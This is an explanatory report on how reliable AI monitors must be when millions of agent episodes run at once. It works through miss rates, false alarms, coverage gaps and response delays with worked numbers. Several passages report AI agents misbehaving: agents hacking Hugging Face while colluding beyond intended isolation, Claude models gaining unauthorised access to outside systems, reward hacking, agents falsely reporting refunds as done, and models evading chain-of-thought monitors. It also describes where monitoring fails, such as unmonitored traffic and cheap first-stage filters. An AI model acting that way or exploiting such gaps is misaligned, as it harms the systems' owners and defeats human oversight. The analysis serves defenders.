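# How reliable AI monitors must be when millions of model instances run at once

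## Monitors, episodes and error rates

An AI monitor is a program, often itself a language model, that reviews the behaviour of another AI system and flags cases that look harmful. Developers use monitors because language models now work as agents that run code, send email and buy things, often for hours with nobody watching. No company employs enough people to review all of this activity. Like any detector, a monitor misses some harmful cases and flags some harmless ones.

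Whether a monitor's error rate is low enough depends on how many cases it has to judge. A detector that misses one harmful case in a thousand may serve a small research project well, but if it monitors millions of copies of a model, it may miss harmful cases every day. Engineers faced a version of this problem decades ago, when they asked how anyone could show that software almost never fails.

### What a monitor reads, and when it acts

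A monitor can examine an agent's actions (the commands it runs, the files it changes, the requests it sends to other services) and its outputs, meaning the text it gives the user. Many models also write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they act. If an agent deletes a folder, its actions show only the deletion, but its reasoning may show whether it thought the folder was unneeded or wanted to hide something. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for programmers who build on the company's models, describes a system that reviews reasoning and actions together. The system checks whether an agent is interpreting its instructions properly where the consequences are serious, such as when it transfers sensitive data.

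Written reasoning helps only if people and monitors can read it and it affects what the model does. Fortune (2026) reported that part of the reasoning of OpenAI's model Astra is not in natural language; OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited the new design to keep the reasoning legible. In its safety report on the model, OpenAI wrote that Astra-class models could evade chain-of-thought monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that comes largely from tests in which the company told the model to evade them. Other monitors read activations instead of text. Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while producing its answer. In *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), Goodfire researchers built probes, small detectors that run on activations, to catch models gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task.

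Some monitors check an action before the agent takes it. Muse, the personal agent that Meta launched in September 2026, cannot reach the internet or a user's connected accounts directly. According to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026), Muse proposes an action, and a separate system called Sentinel allows it, blocks it or passes it to the user for approval. Meta's executives acknowledged that people who have to approve every small step start approving by reflex, so Muse asks about the more sensitive actions and goes ahead with low-risk ones that the user has authorised before.

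OpenAI's system for outside programmers works asynchronously, so the agent does not wait for a verdict before acting. The monitor can stop a conversation, but the action may already be complete by then. A case flagged an hour too late still counts as caught in statistics about monitors, so a monitor with no misses could, in principle, fail to prevent any harm.

Systems also respond to flags in different ways. They may block the agent, alert someone, or pass the case to a second, more expensive reviewer. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists the layers that monitor the company's internal agents: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and finally a human response. One reason to use layers is to save computing. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports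 that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of one set of classifiers from 23% to about 1% by running a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the light check marks as risky. Anything the light check passes never reaches the heavier analysis, so the chain misses at least as much as its first stage does.

A person often does the final review, and people make mistakes too. Srikumar and Nguyen compare this to computer security, where analysts face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false, and routinely miss critical ones. According to OpenAI's guide, a flag means that somebody should review the agent's actions, and does not establish that the agent did anything wrong.

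### Four rates

The unit for counting errors is an *episode*, one complete run of a model on one task or conversation. A *fleet* is all the instances (running copies) of a model that work in parallel in one deployment. An episode is bad if the model does the harmful thing that the monitor is meant to catch, and harmless otherwise. The rates below are meaningful only if that harmful thing is defined beforehand.

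Suppose a fleet completes 10,000 episodes, and suppose that an all-knowing observer sorts them afterwards. The numbers are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad episodes | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Harmless episodes | 199 | 9,751 | 9,950 |
| All episodes | 239 | 9,761 | 10,000 |

Four rates come out of this table:

- The bad-episode rate *b* is the share of all episodes that are bad: 50 of 10,000, or 0.5%.
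- The miss rate *m* is the share of bad episodes that the monitor does not flag: 10 of 50, or 20%. Researchers often report recall, the share that the monitor does flag, which is 80% here. The miss rate is one minus recall.
- The false alarm rate *f* is the share of harmless episodes that the monitor flags: 199 of 9,950, or 2%.
- The undetected failure rate *p* is the share of all episodes that are both bad and missed: 10 of 10,000, or 0.1%.

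The miss rate *m* is the share of bad episodes that the monitor misses, while the undetected failure rate *p* is the share of all episodes that are both bad and missed. If the model rarely misbehaves, *p* can be tiny even when *m* is alarmingly high. A good monitor may still leave many failures undetected if the model misbehaves often.

The table also shows why accuracy, the share of verdicts that are right, is close to useless here. This monitor judges 9,791 of 10,000 episodes correctly, or 97.9%, but a monitor that never flagged anything would judge 99.5% correctly.

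The last rate is the product of two others: *p* = *b* × *m*, or 0.5% × 20% = 0.1%. This holds only when *b* and *m* are averages over the same population of episodes. Suppose half of the 10,000 episodes are coding tasks, with 40 bad episodes of which the monitor misses 2, and the other half are email tasks, with 10 bad episodes of which it misses 8. The miss rate is 5% on code and 80% on email, and 20% overall, as in the table. If a developer tests the monitor only on code and multiplies the 5% miss rate by the overall *b* of 0.5%, the result is 0.025%, a quarter of the true rate. Both inputs are measured correctly, but the 5% covers only coding tasks, while the 0.5% covers both kinds.

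Gaps in coverage also raise the miss rate. According to OpenAI's guide, the misalignment monitor does not cover requests made through the company's Chat Completions interface, although other safety checks still apply. The monitor's miss rate for those requests is therefore 100%. If a tenth of all bad episodes ran through an interface that no monitor covers, the overall miss rate would be at least 10%.

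In practice, the operator sees only the bottom row of the table, 239 flagged episodes and 9,761 unflagged ones. Reviewing the flagged episodes will separate the 40 bad ones from the 199 false alarms. But the ten bad episodes the monitor missed are among the 9,761, and finding out how many it missed means either reading far more episodes than anyone wants to read or testing the monitor on episodes already known to be bad.

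### Per action, per episode, per user

An agent's failure rate can sound much safer when it is given per action than when it is given per episode or per user. Suppose that, on average, one action in 100,000 is harmful and goes undetected. If an episode takes 200 actions, that is one such action for every 500 episodes. If a user runs 500 episodes a year, it is one per user per year.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared how often models answer harmfully when sampled once and when sampled many times. They gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without trying to bypass the models' safety training, and used an automated judge to score the answers. With one answer per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. With 10,000 answers per request, Llama gave at least one harmful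 answer to 74.0% of the requests, and Qwen to 63.9%.

The 74% is a share of requests, and most of the answers behind it may well have been harmless. The model produced the single answers by always choosing its most probable next word, but it sampled the 10,000 at random, so repetition may not explain the whole gap. These figures are also for small open models and may not apply to the largest commercial ones. Even so, the two models tie on one measure and differ by ten percentage points on the other.

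The gap between the error rate per step and the error rate per episode grows with the length of the episode, because each step is another chance to go wrong. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the persistence that lets long-running models solve hard problems also gives them more opportunities for unwanted actions. During limited internal use of one such model, the company saw new kinds of failure that its pre-deployment tests had missed, and it paused access.

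An episode can be millions of tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one). In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the evaluation group METR investigated. *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) recounts that the agents left about 1,300 transcripts, many of them that long. METR had AI systems do much of the reading and spent roughly $400,000 on the analysis. By the definition above, a transcript of that length and a two-line chat can each count as one episode, so we can learn little about either from a rate averaged over both.

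The miss rate also depends on whether misses are counted by action or by episode. If an agent takes three harmful actions in one episode and the monitor flags one of them, the monitor has missed two actions but caught the episode. Counting by episode is probably fair when harm builds up slowly, as long as the flag comes in time. It makes the monitor look more reliable than it is when a single action completes the harm, such as sending out a password.

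### The size of a fleet

By mid-2025 people were sending ChatGPT about 2.5 billion messages a day, or roughly 29,000 a second, according to the United Nations University digest *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. ChatGPT then had more than 700 million weekly users. eWEEK's *ChatGPT Nears 1 Billion Weekly Users in Record Growth Surge* (2026) put the figure at around 900 million by February 2026. One conversation usually holds several messages, so there are fewer episodes than messages, but the number of episodes must still be very large.

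Agents are fewer and can do more damage. More than 10 million people in the United States and Canada set up Muse accounts in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). A quarter of them use the agent daily, and the most common use is shopping, with an average purchase of over $200, as Meta's chief executive told analysts in remarks that Osmonbekov (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*, reported. That makes some 2.5 million daily users. If each ran a single episode a day, the invented undetected failure rate of 0.1% from the table would mean 2,500 undetected bad episodes every day. To bring that down to an average of one a day, *p* would have to be 1 in 2.5 million. (Muse's real rate may be far better or worse than 0.1%.)

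### Three things people call a guarantee

When a developer gives an assurance that a monitor works, the assurance may be any of three quite different statements.

The weakest claim is a measured rate. The monitor in the table missed 10 of 50 bad episodes, so its measured miss rate is 20%. That figure describes only those 50 episodes, and another 50 would very likely give a different one.

An upper confidence bound on the miss rate accounts for bad luck in the sample. For example, 10 misses in 50 independent trials give a 95% upper bound of about 32%. Whatever the true miss rate is, this method will produce a bound at or above it at least 95% of the time in the long run. However, the calculation assumes that the test episodes resemble the episodes to come. This assumption can easily fail for monitors because the miss rate depends on the model under review as much as on the monitor, so a model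 that starts to misbehave in a new way has, in effect, a new miss rate.

The strongest kind of bound holds however the model behaves. For example, a program in a container with no network connection cannot send a file to a stranger. *How We Built Safety Into Muse* (Sheasha, 2026) describes several similar limits: the software that runs the agent sits in an isolated cell, that software has no access to real credentials, and the agent cannot override Sentinel. Meta claims that following its earlier design rule, the *Agents Rule of Two*, "deterministically" reduces the severity of security risks.

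If the isolation works as designed, no action gets past Sentinel without a check. That guarantee does not extend to whether Sentinel decides each case correctly, which remains a matter of error rates, and Sheasha says outright that Muse "can and will still make mistakes". Hard limits also make an agent less useful. An agent that cannot send email cannot leak a secret by email, but it cannot answer email either. Srikumar and Nguyen also object to relying on constraints alone, because constraints assume that somebody has predicted the failure. They argue that monitoring exists for failures that nobody predicted.

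So developers use both, and the strength of their assurances varies across the system. Measuring a rate on a few hundred test episodes is easy. It is harder to know which of the stronger statements a developer can honestly make about a fleet that runs millions of episodes a day, because at that scale even a very small *p* leaves somebody with an undetected failure.

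## From the error rate of one episode to a failure somewhere

If Muse reduced its average to one undetected failure a day, it would have none on more than a third of days and two or three on some others. An operator who wants to know how likely a failure is, as well as how many to expect, needs one more formula.

### At least one failure in N episodes

The chance that a single episode does not end in an undetected failure is 1 − *p*. Suppose that episodes are independent, so that the outcome of one gives no information about the outcome of any other. Then the chance that *N* episodes all pass without an undetected failure is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *N* times. Subtracting this from 1 gives the chance of at least one:

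1 − (1 − *p*)^*N* ≈ 1 − e^(−*Np*)

The approximation works because 1 − *p* is almost exactly e^(−*p*) when *p* is small (e ≈ 2.718). *Np* is the expected number of undetected failures, meaning the average over many days like this one.

Suppose a fleet completes 100 million episodes a day (*N* = 10^8), one episode in a million is bad (*b* = 10^−6), and the monitor misses 5% of the bad ones (*m* = 5%). On average, the fleet produces 100 bad episodes a day, of which the monitor flags 95 and misses 5. The undetected failure rate *p* is 5 × 10^−8, and *Np* is 5. The chance of at least one miss on a given day is 1 − e^(−5), or 99.3%, which leaves an average of two or three days a year without a miss.

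The expected number and the probability are nearly equal while both are small, and they separate as *Np* approaches 1:

| Expected misses (*Np*) | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 1 | 63.2% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

The expected number of failures is easy to confuse with the chance of at least one. In a footnote, Angell and colleagues consider a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output, and put the chance of at least one harmful output at approximately 1. The expected number is 1, but the chance of at least one is 63%. Their point about scale still holds.

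Real episodes do not all carry the same risk. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) therefore gives each query *i* its own probability *p_i* of producing the behaviour. The chance of at least one occurrence is then 1 − ∏(1 − *p_i*), where ∏ denotes the product over all queries. If every *p_i* is small, this is again close to 1 − e^(−*Np*), with *p* now the average. The chance is almost the same whether the risk is spread evenly over a hundred million episodes or concentrated in a thousand of them, provided the total risk is the same. But if it is concentrated, a developer who tests a few hundred typical episodes will probably not include any of the risky thousand.

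Risk can be very concentrated. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. That is about one incident per 120 million transcripts, but all four happened in cybersecurity tests built by the same outside partner and connected to the open internet by a configuration error. The average therefore greatly understates the risk in those tests and probably overstates it for most other transcripts.

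The formula also treats misses as independent, which is a strong assumption for copies of one model. Without independence, the expected number of misses would still be 5 a day, but the 99.3% probability would no longer hold.

### How many episodes, and how many at once

The formula doesn't depend on how many episodes run at the same moment. If each episode in the example lasts ten minutes, about 700,000 are running at any time, and if each lasts four hours, about 17 million are. Either way, the expected number of misses is 5 a day. A single instance that ran the same 100 million ten-minute episodes one after another would also have 5 expected misses, but it would take about 1,900 years.

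When instances run in parallel, more episodes finish before anyone can react. Suppose an operator needs an hour to stop a model after the first alarm. In that hour the fleet completes more than four million episodes, about four of them bad, while a single instance completes six, almost certainly none of them bad.

*N* also grows. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of active users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, rose more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. More than 10% of users manage three or more Codex agents at once at some point each week. Growth has been faster inside OpenAI. According to Emberson, in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*, the value of its researchers' coding-agent use, at the prices the company charges outside programmers, has recently doubled roughly every month. User counts and spending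 don't translate directly into numbers of episodes; spending, for example, also rises when episodes get longer.

If the number of episodes in the example rose fivefold while *b* and *m* stayed the same, expected misses would rise from 5 to 25 a day. To keep the risk constant, a developer has to reduce *p* by the same factor by which *N* rises. An assurance may therefore become out of date within months even though neither the model nor the monitor has got worse.

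### Working backwards from a target

An operator can also start from the risk it is willing to accept and ask what error rate that allows. If *P* is the acceptable chance of any undetected failure in *N* episodes, then

*p* = −ln(1 − *P*) / *N*

where ln is the natural logarithm. For small *P* this is roughly *P*/*N*.

Suppose the operator will accept a 1% chance of any miss in a year. The expected number of misses a year must then be below −ln(0.99), or about 0.01005. The fleet runs 3.65 × 10^10 episodes a year, so *p* must be below about 2.75 × 10^−13. With *b* still at one in a million, the miss rate *m* must be below about 2.75 × 10^−7, or one miss in every 3.6 million bad episodes. The fleet would take about a century to produce that many, at 36,500 a year. The 5% monitor's miss rate is roughly 180,000 times too high.

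The requirement depends heavily on the period as well as on the risk:

| Accepted chance of any miss | Period | Highest permitted miss rate *m* |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | One day | 0.69% |
| 1% | One day | 0.01% |
| 50% | One year | 0.0019% |
| 1% | One year | 0.0000275% |

A 1% daily risk of at least one miss adds up to a 97% chance of at least one over a year. Showing that a monitor achieves even the less extreme of these miss rates takes a great many test episodes already known to be bad.

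The target constrains the product of *b* and *m*, so the operator could leave the monitor alone and improve the model instead. With *m* at 5%, *b* would have to fall to 5.5 × 10^−12, which for this fleet means one bad episode every five years. Or the developer could improve both, cutting *b* by a factor of 1,000 and *m* by a factor of about 180. Either option would require a large improvement. When a target seems to require a nearly perfect monitor, the requirement often applies to the model and the monitor together, and somebody has to decide how much each should improve.

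### Episodes the monitor never sees

So far the monitor has reviewed every episode. If a share *u* of bad episodes runs where it has no coverage, it misses all of those plus a fraction *m* of the rest, so the effective miss rate is

*u* + (1 − *u*) × *m*

This never falls below *u*, however good the monitor becomes. Even with a perfect monitor, the operator could leave only 27 of the 100 million daily episodes unreviewed and still meet the target of a 1% chance in a year, assuming that bad behaviour is as common in the unreviewed episodes as in the rest.

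It therefore makes sense to prove coverage and skill separately. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) do this in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, which lists claims they want independent evaluators to test inside AI companies. One claim is that monitors operate in every internal setting where the developer uses its models, and another is that the monitors would detect a rogue agent.

*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes a three-week exercise in which an employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, worked inside OpenAI. One of their main aims was to estimate how much of the company's internal agent activity the monitor reviewed. They estimated that 75% to 94% of agent traffic from OpenAI's strongest models and 99.2% of traffic from internal Codex agents was eligible for monitoring, according to *Agents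 could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026). However, a gap that OpenAI fixed during the exercise had left about 10% of the eligible Codex traffic unmonitored from May to July.

Using these shares as values of *u* in the running example raises the 5 misses a day to 5.8 at 99.2% coverage, 10.7 at 94% and 28.8 at 75%. These figures are rough because the evaluators measured shares of traffic, while *u* is a share of bad episodes. The two are equal only if the model misbehaves equally often in monitored and unmonitored traffic. If a tenth of all episodes run unmonitored and go wrong three times as often as the others, they account for a quarter of the bad episodes. The figures could also be too high, because the monitor may still catch an episode when a gap hides only part of it.

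Searches after the fact have the same weakness. Anthropic first looked for incidents in roughly 141,000 transcripts of tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and it found three. The automated search that selected those transcripts had missed another set from tests with internet access. A fourth incident was in that set, so reading the original 141,000 more carefully would not have found it. The incident dated from January 2026, but Anthropic came across the missed transcripts only in August, while collecting material to share with METR.

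Where should a developer put its effort? Here are the expected misses per day in the running example if the developer halves one quantity and leaves the other two alone:

| | *u* = 1% | *u* = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5.95 | 14.5 |
| Halve *b* | 2.98 | 7.25 |
| Halve *m* | 3.48 | 12.25 |
| Halve *u* | 5.48 | 9.75 |

Halving *b* always halves the misses. Halving the larger of *m* and *u* prevents more misses than halving the smaller, and when they are equal, halving either prevents the same number. With a tenth of bad episodes unmonitored, even perfecting the monitor would only reduce the misses from 14.5 to 10, whereas extending the existing monitor to every episode would reduce them to 5. I would guess that extending coverage is often easier too, since it requires engineering more than research, but that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

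The calculation that makes lowering *b* look like the best option in the table assumes that *m* stays the same as the model improves. Suppose a developer trains away 90 of the 95 daily bad episodes that the monitor flags and none of the 5 that it misses. Bad episodes fall from 100 a day to 10, but the miss rate rises from 5% to 50%, and the monitor still misses 5 a day.

### What counts as a failure of the whole system

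How serious 5 misses a day would be depends on the consequences of each miss. If an assistant orders the wrong shoes, the user can return them, but if it publishes a company's master password, the company may not be able to reverse the damage. The operator has to state which outcome it wants to avoid before it can calculate the chance of that outcome.

If a single miss is enough to cause a failure, the probability of a failure somewhere is 1 − e^(−*Np*), as above, and the monitors must have the tiny miss rates already given.

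Often the operator can absorb some misses and is in trouble only if there are more than *k* of them in a day. The number of rare, independent events in a fixed period follows what statisticians call a Poisson distribution. Writing λ for the expected number *Np*, the chance of exactly *i* misses is e^(−λ) × λ^*i* / *i*!, where *i*! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *i* (and 0! is 1). Adding these up from 0 to *k* and subtracting from 1 gives

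P(more than *k* misses) = 1 − Σ e^(−λ) λ^*i* / *i*!, summed over *i* = 0, 1, ..., *k*

With λ = 5, the chance of more than ten misses in a day is 1.4%, so it happens on about five days a year. The chance of more than twenty in a day is about 1 in 12 million, and even over a year it comes to only 0.003%. Tolerance for a few misses changes the requirement on the monitor enormously. To keep the yearly chance of any day with more than ten misses at 1%, the operator needs a miss rate of about 2.3%, where a ban on any miss at all needed 0.0000275%. (These reassuring numbers lean heavily on independence, because misses that come in clusters make very bad days much more common.)

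Then there are harms that need several successes in a row. An agent might have to complete *r* separate bad episodes, with the monitor missing every one, before it does any serious damage. If the misses are independent, a chain of *r* episodes escapes detection with probability *m*^*r*, or more generally with the product of the miss rates at each step. For *A* attempted chains, the chance that at least one succeeds is

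1 − (1 − *m*^*r*)^*A* ≈ 1 − e^(−*A* × *m*^*r*)

Suppose that 100 such chains begin each day, that the agent never fails for any other reason, and that the first catch ends a chain. With *m* at 5%, the results over a year are:

| Steps needed (*r*) | Expected undetected chains a year | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,825 | nearly 100% |
| 2 | 91 | nearly 100% |
| 3 | 4.6 | 99% |
| 4 | 0.23 | 20% |
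| 5 | 0.011 | 1.1% |

So a mediocre monitor gives nearly the same protection against a five-step harm as an almost perfect one gives against a one-step harm. Anthropic (2025) drew a similar distinction in a pilot risk report on its model Claude Opus 4, arguing that its evidence gave strong reassurance about routes to harm that would need long, reliable execution and evasion of detection, but less reassurance about harm from one-off actions.

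However, requiring more steps helps only if the monitor gets a fresh chance to catch the agent at each one. If 1% of chains run entirely unmonitored, they escape detection whether they have two steps or twenty. In the example, that is one undetected chain a day, compared with the 0.011 a year that the table gives for five steps.

### Whether repeated attempts help the defender

The yearly figures above assume that the operator reads the monitor's flags but changes nothing in response. In the running example, the monitor flags about 34,700 bad episodes a year. A real operator would presumably investigate the first one and fix the model or switch it off.

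That is the basis of an argument that scale helps the defender. A model that misbehaves across a large fleet gives the monitor many chances to catch it. With 95 flagged bad episodes a day, the first flag comes after about 15 minutes on average. In a fleet a hundred times smaller, it would take about 25 hours. At a miss rate of *m*, the expected number of misses before the first catch is *m*/(1 − *m*), which is 0.05 for the 5% monitor. A monitor that missed half of all bad episodes would let one through, on average, before it caught one. If the argument is sound, a monitor that catches little more than half of bad episodes is good enough, and nobody needs a miss rate of one in several million.

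It needs four premises:

1. Misses are independent of one another.
2. One catch exposes the rest of the misbehaviour.
3. The response is fast.
4. No single miss is fatal.

If a monitor misses 5% of bad episodes and its misses are independent, the chance that it misses ten in a row is about 1 in 10 trillion. But a 5% average could also describe a monitor that always catches 95 kinds of misbehaviour and never catches 5 others, all equally common. That monitor would miss those 5 kinds even if the model tried them millions of times. Agents may also not act separately. METR (2026) found that in the Hugging Face attack of July 2026, roughly 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate were in contact with one another, and 700 of them took part in the attack.

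Whether catching one bad episode exposes the rest depends on why the model misbehaves. If all 100 bad episodes a day have the same cause, a single investigation may find it and a single fix may remove it. If they have 100 unrelated causes, catching one leaves the other 99 in place. But the more the episodes have in common, the harder it is to treat the monitor's misses as independent, because whatever hides one episode from the monitor is more likely to hide the others too. A defender would want the episodes to share a cause that an investigator can find, yet differ in ways that keep the monitor from missing them all together. That can happen, but I see no reason to assume it.

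People also have to understand what they have caught. According to OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident, a security tool raised an alert on June 27 about activity inside the company's research environment. Responders traced it to a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents were using an internal service in unintended ways, and on-call staff advised that the run did not need to be stopped. After a second alert on July 5, OpenAI took the compromised service offline and made several fixes. Evaluations resumed on July 7. The activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in began the next day, through a different vulnerability. OpenAI detected it on July 19 and put initial containment in place on July 20.

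Both alerts were correct, but neither prevented what followed. In OpenAI's favour, these evaluations ran without the safeguards it uses in its products, which it maintains would have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. Anthropic's experience is more encouraging for the premise that one catch should expose the rest. Finding the fourth incident prompted the search of 481 million transcripts, in which a first scan picked out 9.2 million for Claude to review. The search found all four known incidents again and nothing else as serious, though it happened months after the events.

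The speed of the response is the easiest premise to put numbers on. During a delay of *T* days the example fleet produces 100*T* more bad episodes, and the monitor misses 5% of them:

| Response delay | Bad episodes in that time | Expected misses | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 4 | 0.2 | 19% |
| 2.8 hours | 12 | 0.6 | 44% |
| 1 day | 100 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 3 days | 300 | 15 | nearly 100% |

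A one-day delay therefore brings back the 5 misses that the argument was supposed to rule out. The delay also makes a larger fleet worse for the defender. A fleet ten times larger gets its first flag in a minute and a half instead of 15 minutes, but it has 50 misses during the same day of delay. To keep that number at 5, the operator would have to respond ten times faster.

OpenAI says its monitoring is meant to let responders step in before incidents escalate, and they have sometimes done so quickly. *AI systems could cover up misbehavior* (Rein, 2026) links to an OpenAI account of one incident in which the monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later. The run ended 2.5 hours after that. The total is the 2.8 hours in the table, most of it human decision time. Stopping a model that millions of people are using would be a much bigger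 decision than stopping this one run.

Other cases took longer. *Evaluation Blindness (2026)* gives a median time to detection of 72 hours for 13 publicly documented safety and compliance incidents in AI systems. The sample is small, and incidents that become public may be unusually bad, but the median also leaves out incidents that nobody ever detected. It covers only the time to detection, before any response begins. In the Hugging Face case, 12 days passed between the start of the activity on July 8 and the first containment. A 12-day delay in the example fleet would mean 60 misses.

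The remaining premise, that no single miss is fatal, is surely true for most of what agents do, since companies can refund purchases and restore deleted files from backups. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes separate claims about catastrophic harm from reversible and from irreversible threats. The distinction is necessary because catching the next attempt is a remedy only for reversible threats. Jones and colleagues also single out risks "where even a single failure can be catastrophic".

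The premise can also be partly true, with only a share *q* of misses doing irreversible damage. The chance of at least one such miss is then 1 − e^(−λ*q*), where λ is again the expected number of misses. If *q* is one in a thousand and the operator completely stops the misbehaviour a day after the first catch, the chance is about 0.5%. If the operator never responds, it is 84% within a year.

Responding to the first catch can't help with a miss that comes before it. A monitor with a 5% miss rate has a 5% chance of missing the first bad episode, regardless of the fleet's size or the speed of the response. Where one miss would be catastrophic, the operator would have to improve the monitor to lower that 5%, or else make the first bad episode very unlikely.

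## How false alarms limit the miss rate

An operator can lower a monitor's miss rate without improving the monitor, by having it flag more episodes. A monitor that flagged everything would miss nothing, but people would have to review the fleet's entire output. The number of false alarms the operator can handle therefore limits how low the miss rate can go.

### Scores and thresholds

Most monitors score each episode by how suspicious it looks. The operator chooses a threshold, and the monitor flags every episode that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more bad episodes but also flags more harmless ones, so *m* falls and *f* rises.

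Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, measured this trade-off for "false success", such as an agent telling a customer that a refund has gone through when the database shows no refund. The study used 9,876 simulated customer-service runs from eight model families, including 616 false successes. A simple detector based on word patterns ranked the runs, and Advani recorded what it caught when it flagged the top 5%, 10% or 20%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are false successes. Brackets give 95% intervals, and the last column is calculated from the others.

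| Share of runs flagged | Recall | Miss rate *m* | Precision | False alarm rate *f* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% (43–59) | 49% | 72% (57–86) | 1.5% |
| 10% | 72% (63–80) | 28% | 50% (40–60) | 5.4% |
| 20% | 89% (82–95) | 11% | 31% (24–38) | 15% |

Cutting the miss rate from 49% to 11% costs about ten times as many false alarms.

Advani also reports that the best language-model judge caught only 13% of false successes at the 10% flag rate. That comparison is harsher on the judge than it should be. The judge's recall and precision imply that about 45% of its test runs were false successes, compared with 7% for the detector, and even a perfect judge that flags a tenth of such a set can catch only 22% of them. (The judge did rank the runs less accurately than the detector.)

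A better monitor can lower both the false alarm rate and the miss rate. In *AgentForesight*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to watch teams of agents and raise an alarm at the first decisive error. The model raised false alarms on 2.4% of sound runs and named the exact faulty step in 59.5% of failed ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a general-purpose model without this training, raised false alarms on 43.2% of sound runs and named the exact step in 54.0% of failed ones. The test runs came from the same collection as the training runs, which probably helped the small model.

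With some scores, the operator has no useful threshold to choose. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) asked a language model to score 660 agent runs from 0 to 100 on how likely each was to have failed. The model gave a score of 100 to 640 runs, including all 64 successful ones, and a score of 0 to the other 20. Any threshold between 0 and 100 therefore flags the same 640 runs.

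### Precision when bad episodes are rare

Of *N* episodes, *Nb* are bad, and the monitor flags a share 1 − *m* of them. The other *N*(1 − *b*) are harmless, and it flags a share *f* of those. Dividing the true alerts by all alerts gives

precision = *b*(1 − *m*) / (*b*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *b*)*f*)

In the running example, 100 of the 100 million daily episodes are bad and the monitor flags 95 of them. If *f* is 0.1%, it also flags about 100,000 harmless episodes, so fewer than one alert in a thousand is real. Here is the same calculation for other values of *f*, on the generous assumption that *m* stays at 5% as the threshold rises:

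| False alarm rate *f* | False alarms a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000,000 | 0.0095% |
| 0.1% | 100,000 | 0.095% |
| 0.01% | 10,000 | 0.94% |
| 0.001% (10^−5) | 1,000 | 8.7% |
| 0.0001% (10^−6) | 100 | 49% |

When the base rate of misbehavior, *b*, is much smaller than the false alarm rate, *f*, precision (the share of alarms that are correct) is roughly *b*(1 − *m*)/*f*, where *m* is the miss rate. Cutting *f* tenfold then raises precision about tenfold, while cutting *m* from 5% to zero raises it by only about a twentieth.

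In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (1999) made this argument about software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a site that produces a million log records a day, 20 of which come from intrusions. If a detector catches every intrusion record and raises one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, 66% of its alarms are real. If it misses 30% of the intrusion records, 58% are still real. With one false alarm per 1,000 harmless records, only about 2% are real even if the detector catches every intrusion record. Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for such systems.

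Tests of detectors for agents show the same effect. Naagarajan and Streif also built a detector that combines a model's activations with other signals. At a false alarm rate of 10%, it caught 63.2% of failed runs with a precision of 98%, but 87% of the runs in the test had failed. They calculated that precision would fall to 25% if 5% of runs failed, and to 6% if 1% did. Halving the false alarm rate would raise precision to 38% and 10% respectively, but the detector would then catch 57.6% of failures.

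Test sets usually contain a far higher share of bad cases than a deployment does. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples. The test set in *StepShield* (2026) is closer to real conditions, with 8.1% of runs being rogue. A language-model judge with 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false alarm rate had a precision of 60% on that set, while fixed rules with 86% recall and a 78% false alarm rate had a precision of 9%. With the same rates in the running example, the judge would raise 5.6 million false alarms a day, and about one alert in 59,000 would be real.

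Precision also depends on which harmless sessions the monitor sees. One detector that Abbasi and colleagues tested flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 0.117 if the rest were all ordinary and 0.039 if they were all hard negatives. The false-alarm rate *f* is therefore an average over a particular mix of work, and it changes when users start giving the agents different tasks.

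### How many alerts people can review

Suppose a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert. Reviewing the 100,000 daily alerts at *f* = 0.1% would take about 2,100 people working eight hours a day, while 1,000 alerts would take 21. If the limit is 1,000 alerts a day and 95 of them are true, at most 905 can be false alarms, so *f* can be no higher than about 9 × 10^−6, or roughly 10^−5.

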